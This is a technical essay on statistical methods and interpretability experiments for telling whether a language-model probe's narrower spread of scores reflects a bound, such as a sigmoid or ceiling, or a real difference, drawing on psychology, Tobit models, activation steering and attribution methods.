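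| Truth of Spanish–English translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 | accuracy |
| Age, gender, education and economic status of users | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 | accuracy |

The New York results came from a small and a large version of Llama-2, and neither clearly beat the floor set by the letters in the place names. The floors were 0.61 for places around the world and 0.46 for places in the United States, but the probes recovered 63% to 77% of the headroom above them. The Othello floor used which player had placed each disc and ignored later flips. A linear probe that classified discs as black or white did worse than this floor, while one that classified them as the player's own or the opponent's recovered 92% of the headroom.

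The truth probes recovered 94% of the headroom when tested on translations. But for probes trained and tested only on the number comparisons, the wording alone gave an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99. The user-attribute results don't settle whether the model represents those attributes. The conversations were written to reveal them, so the floor could be high even if the model does represent them. The Othello ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board. Garg set the other ceilings to 1 because they could not be estimated, which can only make the recovered shares look smaller.

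A ceiling of this kind limits how well a probe can predict a target, whereas a bound limits the values a readout can take. Either can be present without the other. A sigmoid narrows the spread of high scores, but it is reversible in exact arithmetic, so a sufficiently flexible predictor could do as well from the scores as from the latent values. Noise in the input lowers the ceiling on prediction even if every activation is far from any bound. The recovered share of headroom is therefore not a test of whether an activation is saturated.

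Poor prediction can narrow the spread of a probe's outputs even when they are not near a bound. In a least-squares linear regression, the variance of the predictions on the training data equals R² times the variance of the target. If separate probes had R² values of 0.64 and 0.40 in two conditions with equally varied targets, their predictions would have standard deviations of 0.80 and 0.63 times that of the target, making the second spread 21% narrower. Checks for bounds would not detect this, so a researcher who fits a separate probe to each condition should also compare the probes' R² values.

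## Whether a difference in spread survives a model of the bound

When the checks suggest that a bound may have narrowed one condition's spread, the next step is to estimate how much of the difference in spread remains after allowing for the bound. Several methods from neuroscience, psychology and economics can do this. Each assumes something about how the bound acts on the values, and two reasonable assumptions can give opposite answers for the same data. Using these methods on the distress probe below is a proposal, not established practice in interpretability.

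### Comparing subgroups with equal means

Mean-matching avoids modelling the bound and uses the same subgroup means and standard deviations as the plot of spread against mean. A researcher sorts the subgroups into narrow bins by mean, discards some at random until both conditions have the same number in every bin, and compares the standard deviations of the remaining subgroups. Churchland and colleagues matched neurons' firing rates for the same reason.

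The method assumes that a bound has the same effect on subgroups with the same mean. This holds if the readout is the same function in both conditions and the latent values differ only in mean and spread. If the latent spreads are also equal, equal observed means imply equal latent means, so the observed spreads should be equal too. Any difference in observed spread that remains after matching is therefore evidence of a latent difference.

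The estimated size of that difference can still be wrong. Suppose a hard ceiling lies at 1, and condition A has a latent mean of 0 and a latent standard deviation of 1. Condition B has a latent standard deviation of 2 and the same observed mean as A, −0.08. Because the ceiling clips more of B's values, B's latent mean must be higher, about 0.48. The observed standard deviations are 0.87 and 1.34, so matching on the observed mean gives a 1.5-fold difference in spread, although the true difference is twofold.

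Matching needs overlap between the conditions, which the distress example lacks, and if the overlap is slight, the result describes only a few unusual subgroups. Small subgroups also have noisy means, so some severe subgroups will match mild ones only because their means happened to come out low, when they would usually be closer to the ceiling. A researcher can reduce this error by using half the prompts in each subgroup to match the means and the other half to measure the spread. Matching individual scores instead of subgroups would defeat the purpose, because two sets of scores chosen to have the same distribution must also have the same spread.

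### Dividing by the largest possible spread

Psychologists who study changes in mood need a correction that works for individuals. *Sidelining the Mean* (Mestdagh, Pe and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual approach, which is to put both the mean and the standard deviation into a regression. This removes only the linear part of the mean's influence. The coefficient for spread is also hard to interpret, because it describes a change in spread at a fixed mean, and near a bound the mean and spread tend to change together.

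Another approach is to fit a curve relating spread to mean and keep the residuals. This can remove too much, because if the network itself compresses its response to severe distress, mean and spread will be related regardless of the readout. Subtracting the curve will remove that relationship too.

Mestdagh and colleagues propose dividing each standard deviation by the largest one possible at the same mean, which gives a relative standard deviation between 0 and 1. They also derive maximum values for the range, the interquartile range and a measure of change from one rating to the next. The correction changed the conclusion in two of their five data examples. One concerned borderline personality disorder, in which unstable negative emotions are considered a core feature. They suggest that patients' negative emotions may vary more only because they are higher on average.

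The index is unaffected by the mean's position only if the variance is proportional to (M − μ)(μ − m), the maximum variance possible at mean μ. A sigmoid does not produce this proportionality, so the index removes only part of the sigmoid's compression. Two conditions with the same small latent spread and mean scores of 0.5 and 0.95 would still appear to differ in spread by a factor of 2.3.

The index also requires the correct bounds. If a probe's scores cannot exceed 0.98 in practice, the largest possible standard deviation at a mean of 0.95 is 0.17 instead of 0.22, and the index rises by 29%. Raw residual-stream projections have no fixed bound, so the index is undefined for them.

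### Logit transformation and beta regression

A researcher who knows that a sigmoid produced the scores can undo it by converting each score to log-odds, then measure the spread of the log-odds. For the distress prompts, this gives standard deviations of 0.59 and 0.31.

The transformation fails for scores of exactly 0 or 1, whose log-odds are infinite. A common fix is to move these scores slightly inside the scale, but the size of the move can determine the result. Suppose nine prompts have log-odds of 3 and a tenth has a score of 1. Changing that score to 0.999 gives the log-odds a standard deviation of 1.2, while changing it to 0.99999 gives 2.6.

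Mestdagh and colleagues describe a more careful version, which Lesaffre, Rizopoulos and Tsonaka developed for whole-number ratings. It treats a rating of 50 as any value between 49.5 and 50.5, converts those limits to log-odds, and calculates the probability that a normally distributed latent value falls between them. The same method could handle probe scores in bfloat16, which are also rounded to a limited set of values. A score of 1 would then represent every latent value above about 6.2.

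Beta regression models the scores directly. The beta distribution covers the interval from 0 to 1, and researchers often describe it by its mean μ and a precision k. Its variance is

μ(1 − μ)/(1 + k)

The beta regression estimates how the mean μ and the precision k each differ between conditions, so a change in mean alone does not count as a change in precision. The square of the relative standard deviation is the variance divided by its maximum for that mean, μ(1 − μ). For beta-distributed scores this equals 1/(1 + k), so comparing relative standard deviations is equivalent to comparing k.

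Beta distributions with precisions of about 11.5 and 236.5 reproduce the observed means and variances of the mild and severe distress scores. These precisions correspond to the 4.4-fold difference in relative standard deviation, not to the 1.9-fold difference in log-odds. Because a sigmoid produced these scores, the beta distribution is at best an approximation. The choice of model is harder for a score from a closed system, where a researcher cannot see the last step of the computation.

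### Estimating latent mean and spread together

When an instrument clips values at a limit, no transformation can recover them. A Tobit model, which the economist James Tobin introduced, instead uses the fact that they lie at or beyond the limit. It assumes that the latent values follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the floor is a and the ceiling is b, a recorded value y contributes one of three terms to the likelihood:

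- (1/σ) × φ((y − μ)/σ) if y lies between a and b
- Φ((a − μ)/σ) if y equals a
- 1 − Φ((b − μ)/σ) if y equals b

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. A value between the bounds contributes the height of the curve at that value. A value at the ceiling contributes the area above the ceiling, which is the probability that a latent value lies there. Fitting the model means choosing the μ and σ that maximize the product of these terms over all the values.

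A model of the bound can recover the spread that values had before clipping. Suppose the latent values are normally distributed, half of the recorded values lie at a ceiling of 0, and the rest lie 0.80 below it on average. Because half the values are at the ceiling, the latent mean is also 0. In a normal distribution, values below the mean lie 0.80σ below it on average, so the latent standard deviation σ is 1. The standard deviation of the recorded values is only 0.58.

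A censored location-scale model extends this by letting both the mean and the spread differ between conditions:

μ = β₀ + β₁G

log σ = γ₀ + γ₁G

For the distress probe, G is 0 for mild prompts and 1 for severe ones, and exp(γ₁) is the ratio of the severe latent spread to the mild one. A researcher converts the scores to log-odds and treats any score stored as exactly 1 as a latent value of at least 6.2. If the 95% interval for γ₁ excludes zero, the difference in spread survives the correction. In the original example no score reaches 1, so the last two terms are not needed and the result is the same as for the logit transformation.

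The results depend on assuming that the latent distribution is normal, because the model is used to estimate the clipped part of the distribution from the visible part. Even with correct bounds, a skewed latent distribution could produce a false difference in σ.

### How well the corrections perform in simulations

A dispute in psychology prompted Šimkovic and Träuble (2019) to write *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect*. An experiment had found that people judged moral transgressions less harshly after seeing words related to cleanliness. A replication found no such effect, and the original experimenter blamed a ceiling in the ratings. Critics reanalysed the replication with a rank-based test, with the extreme ratings removed and with a Tobit model, and still found no effect. The only point everyone agreed on was that ordinary t-tests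 and analyses of variance are a problem near a ceiling.

Šimkovic and Träuble compared methods by simulating two groups of 50 values whose underlying parameter always differed by the same amount, then moving both groups towards a floor. They repeated this 10,000 times for each setting, using six kinds of distribution. The tests included Welch's t-test, which allows unequal variances, a trimmed t-test, which discards extreme values, and the Mann-Whitney test, which uses only ranks. They also ran the t-test on logarithms or log-odds. The table shows how much lower the share of differences detected was for other tests than for the best one.

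| Simulated data | Best test | Largest gaps, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma | t-test on logarithms | ranks 3.2, plain t-test 6.9, trimmed 20 |
| Beta prime | t-test on logarithms | ranks 20.1, trimmed 60.8 |
| Beta | t-test on log-odds | ranks 19.1 |
| Beta-binomial (whole numbers) | ranks | t-test on log-odds 25.3, trimmed 49.9 |
| Wald | plain t-test, logarithms and ranks similar | trimmed 20 |
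| Ordered categories | all similar except trimmed | not stated |

In most of these cases, even the best test detected fewer differences as the floor effect grew. The more serious errors were those that would make a researcher more certain of the wrong answer. With gamma data, the estimated difference between the raw means shrank towards zero and its confidence interval narrowed as the floor effect grew. A Bayesian test and an equivalence test both switched to favouring no difference. After a log transformation, the estimate stayed close to the true value and its interval widened, which correctly reflected the loss of information, but the Bayesian test still switched to the wrong conclusion.

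The transformation has to suit the bound. With data from a Wald distribution, which is often used to model reaction times, the estimated difference still shrank as the interval narrowed, even after taking logarithms. Šimkovic and Träuble recommend doing calibration studies before choosing a method, to find out how a measure behaves near its limits. For a probe, the weights and the activation function provide much of that information.

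Wang and Li tested Tobit models on paired samples, such as scores before and after training. They simulated normal values, clipped them, and compared the models with a t-test that took the clipped values at face value. If the latent means were equal and the second sample had 1.5 times the latent standard deviation of the first, the ordinary test often reported a difference in means that did not exist. With 100 pairs, its false-positive rates were:

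| Share of first sample at the ceiling | Ordinary t-test | Tobit, maximum likelihood | Tobit, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.2% | 5.9% | 5.4% |
| 20% | 31.9% | 5.2% | 4.9% |
| 30% | 46.0% | 5.4% | 5.6% |

With 500 pairs and 30% at the ceiling, the ordinary test was wrong 99.2% of the time, compared with an expected rate of 5%. This happens because the sample with the wider spread has more values above the ceiling, so clipping lowers its mean further. Unequal spread can thus create a false difference in means, and vice versa, which is a reason to estimate both in one model.

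The correction also changed a result in real data. In a test of 96 young adults who tried to recall a list of 12 words on two occasions, 33% recalled all 12 the first time and 42% the second. The average improvement was 0.18 words in the recorded scores (p = 0.094) and 0.38 words in the Tobit model (p = 0.045).

Wang and Li then tested interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another, with ceilings on both the predictor and the outcome. With 100 people, a moderate correlation between the predictor and the other variable, and 10% of the predictor's values at its ceiling, ordinary regression found a nonexistent interaction 69.8% of the time. The two Tobit versions did so 6.0% and 5.2% of the time. In small samples, however, the maximum-likelihood version failed to reach a solution in up to 18% of simulations, and it also failed on the word-recall data. The Bayesian version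 overestimated a real interaction by up to 20% with 50 people.

These results favour the Tobit model partly because Wang and Li generated the data exactly as the model assumes. Šimkovic and Träuble avoided this because a model will fit data that it generated. They also note that censoring is easy to recognise from the separate peak it leaves at the limit, whereas many real ceilings are gradual. Both studies tested how well the methods compare averages or estimate regression effects, so they provide only indirect evidence about comparisons of spread.

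### The dispute over neurotic people's emotions

Psychologists have applied two of these corrections to the same question about spread and reached opposite conclusions. Neuroticism is a personality trait marked by frequent negative emotions such as anxiety and sadness. Many psychologists also believed that more neurotic people have more variable emotions. To test this, they ask people to rate their emotions many times, calculate each person's standard deviation and correlate it with a neuroticism score. *Neuroticism is Associated With Greater Affective Variability at High Levels of Momentary Affective Well-Being* (2024) cites two meta-analyses that found average correlations of 0.18 across 61 results and 0.28 across 11 datasets.

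People who are low in neuroticism rarely have negative emotions in everyday life, as Leipzig University (2023) notes in a press release. Most of their ratings are therefore close to the bottom of the scale, where there is little room to vary. More neurotic people have higher average ratings, so their ratings could vary more just because they are further from the bottom.

Kalokerinos, Murphy and colleagues (2020), in *Neuroticism may not reflect emotional variability*, tested this explanation on the 11 datasets. The average correlation between neuroticism and emotional variability fell from 0.28 with the ordinary standard deviation to 0.05, not significantly different from zero, with the relative standard deviation of Mestdagh and colleagues. They argued that the link could be a measurement artefact. A later reanalysis put average emotion and the relative standard deviation into one model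 and found a small association between the relative standard deviation and neuroticism (0.10, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.15).

Mader, Arslan and colleagues (2023), in *Emotional (In)stability*, questioned the correction. They used a Bayesian censored location-scale model, in which neuroticism can affect both the average and the spread of a person's latent emotions. Both can also vary between individuals. To compare this model with the relative standard deviation, they simulated 200 people who each gave 30 ratings from 1 to 5. Between 12% and 23% of the ratings were at the floor.

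The next table gives the true and estimated effects of neuroticism. Effects on spread are on a logarithmic scale, so 0.15 means a one-unit increase in neuroticism, about one standard deviation, widens the spread by 16%. The weighted version gives more weight to people whose averages left more room for variation.

| True effect on average | True effect on spread | Censored model | Relative SD | Relative SD, weighted |
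|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.02 | −0.19 | −0.08 |
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.12 | −0.14 | 0.02 |

In the simulation, both methods worked when neuroticism affected only the spread. When it also raised the average, the unweighted relative standard deviation gave the wrong sign, with a 95% interval from −0.19 to −0.08. The weighted version found almost no effect, similar to the near-zero correlation in the real data, even though neuroticism did increase the simulated spread.

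In one example, two people both have a latent standard deviation of 0.33, but one has a latent mean of 1.1, close to the floor, and the other has a latent mean of 2.1. Their ratings have standard deviations of 0.23 and 0.33, so the second person seems to vary more. Dividing these by the largest possible standard deviations at their observed means, 0.85 and 1.79, gives relative values of 0.27 and 0.19, so the first person now seems to vary more. This index overcorrects because the floor reduced the maximum more than it reduced the actual spread. For a sigmoid, the same index undercorrects.

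Mader and colleagues then applied the censored model to 13 datasets with 2,518 people and concluded that neuroticism is associated with more variable negative emotions after all. The results varied more between datasets than this conclusion suggests. The effect on spread was 0.16 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.30) in one dataset and 0.03 (−0.11 to 0.16) in another.

The two studies also used different numbers of datasets, so the correction may not be the only reason they disagree. The simulations show that the correction alone is enough to reverse the sign of an effect. But Mader and colleagues generated the ratings by clipping normal values, as their model assumes, so the simulations do not show that real emotion ratings are censored. Someone who reports no sadness may be at a true zero, like someone who drank no alcohol last week, and in that case the values that the model places below the floor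 do not exist.

Neither correction accounts for differences in how people use a rating scale. Henninger (2025) analysed emotion ratings from 1,254 people and found that those who tended to choose extreme answers also had more variable ratings. Some of the measured variability may therefore reflect this answering habit. A probe could have a similar problem if its direction fits one condition better than the other, because the same change in the representation would then move the score by different amounts in the two conditions.

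### When nearly all values are at the limit

If every value lies at the ceiling, the likelihood depends only on (μ − b)/σ, the distance from the ceiling to the latent mean in standard deviations. The fit keeps improving as this ratio increases, but a distant mean with a wide spread fits exactly as well as a closer mean with a narrow spread and the same ratio. Even if the share at the ceiling is known to be 84%, the latent mean could be 1 unit above the ceiling with a standard deviation of 1, or 10 units above it with a standard deviation of 10.

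The remaining 16% of values can be used to estimate the spread, σ, because they show how far the distribution extends below the ceiling. When fewer values lie below the ceiling, the estimate depends more on the assumed shape of the distribution. If a researcher chooses σ to match the share of values at the ceiling and the average distance of the others below it, then with half the values at the ceiling, assuming a logistic distribution instead of a normal one changes the estimate by about 4%. With 98% at the ceiling, the normal estimate is about 1.5 times the logistic one. A sample of 100 prompts would then have only two values below the ceiling, too few to show which shape is right.

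The other corrections also fail when a mean is exactly at a bound. The observed and maximum standard deviations are then both zero, so the relative standard deviation is undefined. Mader and colleagues had to exclude three of their 200 simulated people for this reason in one simulation and six in another. A Bayesian censored model still returns an estimate for such people, but the estimate comes from its prior assumptions and the rest of the sample. In a probe study, it is better to use the values from before clipping or to collect prompts that score lower.

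### Prompts that share a template

Even a suitable model will produce uncertainty estimates that are too small if it treats related prompts as independent. Researchers often create prompts by filling in templates, such as "I lost my ___ yesterday". Prompts from one template share most of their wording, so their activations are likely to be similar for reasons unrelated to distress. A hundred more versions of the sentence therefore add little information about how distress scores vary across prompts in general.

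For an average, the loss is easy to calculate. If n prompts come from templates with m prompts each, and the correlation between prompts from the same template is r, they are worth about

n/(1 + (m − 1)r)

independent prompts. With 500 prompts from ten templates and a correlation of 0.5, this is about 20. Similarly, the 50 paraphrases that Radwan and colleagues made of each of nine stories may carry much less information than 450 separate stories would.

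Estimates of spread are also less precise when prompts share templates. In the extreme case where all the variation lies between templates, a standard deviation estimated from ten templates has a standard error of about 24%, compared with 3% for 500 independent prompts. With ten templates in each condition, even the 1.9-fold difference in the distress example would not be significant at the 5% level in a standard test of equal variances.

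Prompts from one template are related in the same way as ratings from one person. Mader and colleagues' model gives each person a separate average and spread, and a researcher could do the same for each template. A simpler option is to resample whole templates instead of individual prompts when calculating a confidence interval.

If the same templates appear in both conditions, with "umbrella" in the mild version and "brother" in the severe one, the two scores from each template are also related. Wang and Li had this problem with scores from the same person before and after training. Their software could not directly estimate a correlation between two censored variables, so they added a hidden factor that influenced both scores. Comparing spread between matched prompts would need a similar step, since the usual tests of equal variances assume that the two samples are independent.

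## Experiments that test whether an activation had room to move

Statistical corrections estimate unobserved values, so their results depend on assumptions. With a neural network, a researcher can often measure the value before the bound limits it, or change the activation and see whether the readout changes too.

The table lists four such experiments for the distress probe. For designs marked "Proposed", the predictions come from the arithmetic of bounds, not from experimental results.

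| Experiment | If a bound narrowed the severe spread | If the severe values varied less anyway | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the value before the nonlinearity | The two spreads are equal there | The severe spread is already narrower there | Proposed |
| Grade the prompts from mild to severe | The spread falls as the mean levels off | The spread falls while the mean still rises steadily | Proposed |
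| Push activations towards and away from the bound, then read a later layer | Severe prompts move less towards the bound than away from it | Severe prompts move about equally in both directions | Performed, but for other purposes |
| Shift the mild mean to the severe mean at an earlier layer | The mild spread narrows at a later layer | The mild spread stays wide | Proposed |

Both explanations can be partly right, in which case the results will fall between the two columns.

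### Reading earlier values and grading the prompts

Suppose a ReLU unit's inputs have a standard deviation of 1 in both conditions, with a mean of 1 for mild prompts and −1 for severe ones. If the inputs are normally distributed, the outputs have standard deviations of 0.87 and 0.26. Because the inputs vary equally in both conditions, the floor at 0 produced the whole difference in output spread. If the severe inputs had varied less than the mild ones, this unit would not be the only cause, and the researcher could repeat the comparison at earlier steps.

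Grading the prompts does not require access to the earlier value. A researcher could write each template at several levels of severity, such as losing an umbrella, a phone, a job and a brother, and measure the mean and spread at each level. If the latent mean rises from 0 to 4 in steps of 1, with a constant latent standard deviation of 0.3, the sigmoid scores are approximately:

| Latent mean | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
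|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Standard deviation | 0.075 | 0.059 | 0.031 | 0.014 | 0.005 |

The spread shrinks in step with the gaps between the means. If it shrank while those gaps stayed the same, the sigmoid could not be the cause. This comparison needs roughly equally spaced levels of severity. Human ratings can help choose them, but a rating scale has its own ceiling, and people may give the top rating to both the job event and the brother event. Asking people which of two events is worse avoids that problem.

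### Pushing towards and away from the bound

Activation steering adds a vector to a model's activations while it runs. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write it as

h ← h + αv

The steering vector v is the average activation on text with a concept minus the average on text without it. Its strength, α, can be negative. A strength of 1 moves an activation by the difference between the two averages.

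Researchers have to measure the effect at a later layer than the one where they add the vector. If v is a direction d of length 1, adding αd to h always changes its projection onto d by α, so every prompt appears to have unlimited room at the layer of the push. Some of this trivial movement also reaches later layers, because the residual stream carries the added vector forward. Researchers should therefore subtract α from the projection onto d at the later layer, or measure a quantity that the later layer computes, such as an attention logit.

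Gemma 2's cap on attention logits illustrates how values respond near a bound. The cap turns a raw logit of 50 into 38.1. Adding 10 to the raw logit raises the capped one by 3.6, while subtracting 10 lowers it by 4.9. For a raw logit of 0, the change is 9.9 in either direction. This asymmetry shows up only with fairly large pushes, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough distance. Small pushes are still useful for comparing the conditions, since the same push moves values less where the curve is flat than where it is steep.

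*Curveball Steering* (2026) contains the measurements needed for a headroom test. It steers two small language models at various strengths and applies a linear classifier to the last layer's activations at the end of each response, to see whether steering moved them towards the region associated with a behaviour. The classifier outputs a probability, so a headroom test would also need its log-odds. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) steers at layer 40 with both positive and negative strengths, which leaves half the network to act on the change, but it evaluates the generated text instead of a later activation.

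### Why a flattening curve does not locate the bound

Steering effects often level off as the strength increases. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, report that this happened above a strength of 1.5 in either direction, sometimes with less fluent text. They excluded those strengths and fitted straight lines to the rest. That is reasonable for measuring how well steering works in its useful range, but it removes the data that would show a ceiling. There is also reason to be cautious about their numbers, because one table reports results for layers 35 and 62 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has only 32 layers.

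Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model, the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve as steering strength rises. They then steered eleven language models and used another model to judge whether the concept appeared in the generated text. The curves were mostly S-shaped, although in some cases punctuation became the most likely next token and the text degenerated.

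These curves must level off near a probability of 1, even if the steered activation is far from any bound. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that normalisation produces a separate limit in a full transformer. As the steering strength grows, the added vector dominates the residual stream, and the final logits approach values that depend only on the direction of that vector, not on the prompt.

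A very strong push can therefore create the uniformity the researcher is trying to explain. Suppose two prompts have raw projections of 0 and 5 onto a direction, and the rest of each vector has length 20. In a model of width 4,096, their normalised projections are 0 and 15.5. After a push of 100 along the direction, they are 62.8 and 62.9. The push removes nearly all of the difference, and it would do the same in any condition.

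An average over prompts can also level off because steering has opposite effects on different prompts. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that the standard steering method moves behaviour the wrong way on many inputs. If stronger steering increased the effect on most prompts but reversed it on a growing minority, the average could stay flat while the individual effects became larger. A separate curve for each prompt would show this.

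The scoring method can also miss an effect. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), a steering strength of about 0.005 was a safe starting point for every model, but at 0.03 or above, Qwen2.5 models began to produce Chinese words that matched the target emotion. A scorer that counted only English words could record this as a loss of effect. Sampling would also usually hide a real rise in a concept's probability from 0.01% to 0.1%, because a concept with a probability of 0.1% will be absent from 32 sampled responses about 97% of the time.

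An activation that does not respond at all is not necessarily at a bound. When Finlayson and colleagues steered English text towards Chinese, some activations never produced a Chinese token at any steering strength. Most of these came from the middle of a word, where the next token has to complete that word.

A researcher could find where the effect levels off by measuring it at each step between the push and the output. If the logit difference keeps rising while the probability levels off, the softmax is causing the flattening. If the raw projection keeps rising while the normalised one levels off, normalisation is causing it. If the effect shrinks gradually over many layers, the activation may lie on a plateau.

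The pushes should also be about as large as the natural differences between prompts. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, damage to predictions grows with the square of the push's strength when the push is small. Halving a small push therefore cuts the damage to about a quarter, but typically cuts the intended effect only by about half.

### Moving one condition's mean

The most direct test of the ceiling explanation would be to shift the mild prompts' activations to where the severe ones are. At an earlier layer, the researcher subtracts the average mild activation from the average severe one and adds the result to every mild activation. Because each activation shifts by the same vector, their spread at that layer doesn't change. The researcher then runs the remaining layers and measures the spread where the original difference appeared.

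In the earlier example of Gemma 2's attention logits, the cap reduced the standard deviation from 2 to 0.84 in the condition with a mean of 50 but hardly changed it in the condition with a mean of 0. If the first condition is the severe prompts and the second is the mild ones, adding 50 to the mild logits before the cap also reduces their standard deviation to 0.84, so the difference in means explains the whole difference in spread. In a network without a cap, where the severe logits simply varied less, the shifted mild logits would still have a standard deviation of 2. Lowering the severe logits gives a second check, because their spread should widen if a ceiling had narrowed it.

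The test is easiest to interpret when the two spreads are similar at the earlier layer. If they already differ there, the steps between the two layers can account only for a change in their ratio. Even a clear narrowing is not necessarily an artefact, because the flattening may be part of the network's own computation.

The difference between the severe and mild averages also includes features other than distress. Severe prompts may mention hospitals or death more often, and shifting mild activations in those directions might cause the narrowing. The researcher can repeat the test using only the part of the difference that lies along the distress direction. If the full shift narrows the activations but this partial shift has no effect, a ceiling on distress is not the explanation.

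### Why gradients mislead in flat regions

These experiments require many runs of the model. A gradient takes much less compute, because one backward pass gives the slope of the output with respect to every activation. However, a slope near zero does not prove either that an activation has no room to move or that it has no influence.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the problem with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient attributes none of the output to x, although the output would be 0 if x were 0. Raising x further cannot increase the output, but lowering it below 1 would reduce the output.

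Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x and multiplies it by the distance:

(x − x′) × ∫₀¹ f′(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The slope is 1 from 0 to 1 and 0 from 1 to 2. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives 1, the actual change in the output. With several inputs, the contributions always add up to the total change.

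When an output is saturated, changing one input at a time can miss that input's contribution, just as the gradient can. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network whose output is the sum of two inputs, capped at 1. If both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 leaves the output at 1. The paper's method, DeepLIFT, compares each unit's activation with its value on a reference input. If both inputs are 0 in the reference, the output is 1 above its reference value, and DeepLIFT assigns each input a contribution of 0.5.

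In language models, the same difficulty affects attribution patching, which approximates activation patching by multiplying the difference between the stored and original activations by the gradient at the original activation. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that this misses important components when attention is saturated. If only one token's attention logit varies, the softmax becomes a sigmoid. If patching then lowers the sigmoid's input from 6 to −2, the attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88, but extrapolating from the slope at 6 gives a drop of only 0.02.

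Kramár and colleagues corrected this by recalculating the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after it. Correcting all the attention components together takes less computation than running the model twice. In one test on the language model Pythia-12B, this correction accounted for most of the reduction in missed attention components. They also found that a component's direct effect on the output can nearly cancel its effect through later layers, and a small error in the approximation can then make its estimated effect far too small. A tiny gradient-based estimate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that anything is saturated.

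*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives another example that doesn't involve a bound. Suppose attention puts a weight of 0.5 on each of two tokens that carry the same information. Lowering either token's logit moves weight to the other, so the output stays the same and the slope is zero, even though both weights are in the middle of their range. Only lowering both logits together changes the output. Edin and colleagues therefore divide the logits by a number greater than 1 when they calculate gradients, which flattens the softmax. The slope in this example is zero because one token compensates for the other, although *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes Edin and colleagues' explanation as saturation of the softmax gradient.

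Integrated gradients are still used for this problem. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) applies them to the connections between a model's components because a fully active neuron can matter a great deal and still have a slope near zero. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which covers models up to Pythia-70m, found that attribution patching estimates were negatively correlated with the measured effects once training had converged, and it also used integrated gradients as the remedy. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) offers a second-order correction, which accounts for how the slope changes as well as the slope itself.

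But integrated gradients depend on the chosen baseline and path, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses a ReLU unit to show that they can miss an effect if the output is flat along the whole path. In a simpler version, the output is ReLU(x − 2). Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the slope is zero everywhere, so the attribution is zero too. That is correct for the change from 0 to 1, but an input of 3 would give an output of 1. A test of headroom has to try values beyond the input, but integrated gradients use only values on the path from the baseline to the input.

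### Positive controls and sham interventions

If a push has no effect, the activation may have had no room to move, or the experiment may have been unable to detect a change. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, faced a similar ambiguity when testing whether language models can tell when someone has altered their internal computation. Eight models answered no better than chance. Ferrara treats such a null result as informative only if the alteration left a signal and the procedure could have registered a correct report of it.

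To check that the signal existed, Ferrara trained linear probes on the altered layer in two of the models. The probes distinguished altered from unaltered runs with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy (chance was 50%). The rule was to leave a location out of the main analysis if a probe found almost no signal there. To check the procedure, Ferrara trained a version of one model to report alterations. In a test with new directions, it correctly identified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs.

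Sham runs follow the same procedure as the others but alter nothing inside the model. Without them, a model that always answered "yes" would seem to detect every alteration. In a steering experiment, a run at strength 0 serves as a sham. *From Behavior to Mechanism* used one to check whether the steering software itself changed the responses.

A random push is another useful control, because any disturbance may change the spread. Researchers usually match its length to that of the real push, but Ferrara argues that a random direction of the same length tends to disturb the model less. It is better to match the two pushes by their effect on the next-token probabilities, though this is hard to do. In one model the effects were closely matched, at 0.231 and 0.234 on a measure of how far the probabilities had moved, but in another the random push was about 40% too strong.

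A researcher could check a headroom test by running it on altered data where the answer is known. Clipping the mild activations at a known value creates a ceiling, which the test should detect. Moving each mild activation halfway towards the mild mean creates a real difference in spread without a ceiling, so the test should not report one. The differences introduced should be about as large as the one under investigation. Ferrara's trained model gave perfect answers, which shows that the procedure can detect a strong signal but is little evidence that it can detect weak ones.

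Perfect scores can also hide further changes. Ferrara's probes made no errors on 48 test examples at later layers, where the signal was easier to read than at the altered layer. If the signal strengthened beyond that point, accuracy could not rise any further. A continuous measure, such as the distance between the two groups in standard deviations, would not have this ceiling.

A non-significant result is not enough to show that an activation could not move. Ferrara used an equivalence test to determine how large an effect the data could rule out, and found that the models' advantage over chance was below 0.15 percentage points of AUC. A headroom study could likewise report the largest movement consistent with its data and compare it with the movement that the same push produces in the other condition.

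### Length as a rival cause

Ruling out a bound still leaves other explanations for unequal spread, including conversation length, which is easy to overlook. *Geometry of Divergence* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how widely language models' activations spread over the course of each many-turn conversation. Failed conversations tended to be longer because of retries and stalls, and a longer conversation accumulates more variance whether or not it succeeds.

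Doubling the length of a conversation could almost double an activation's variance, even if the individual steps are no different. If each turn moves the activation by an independent random step with a variance of 1, the expected variance is 1.8 across ten successive states and 3.5 across twenty.

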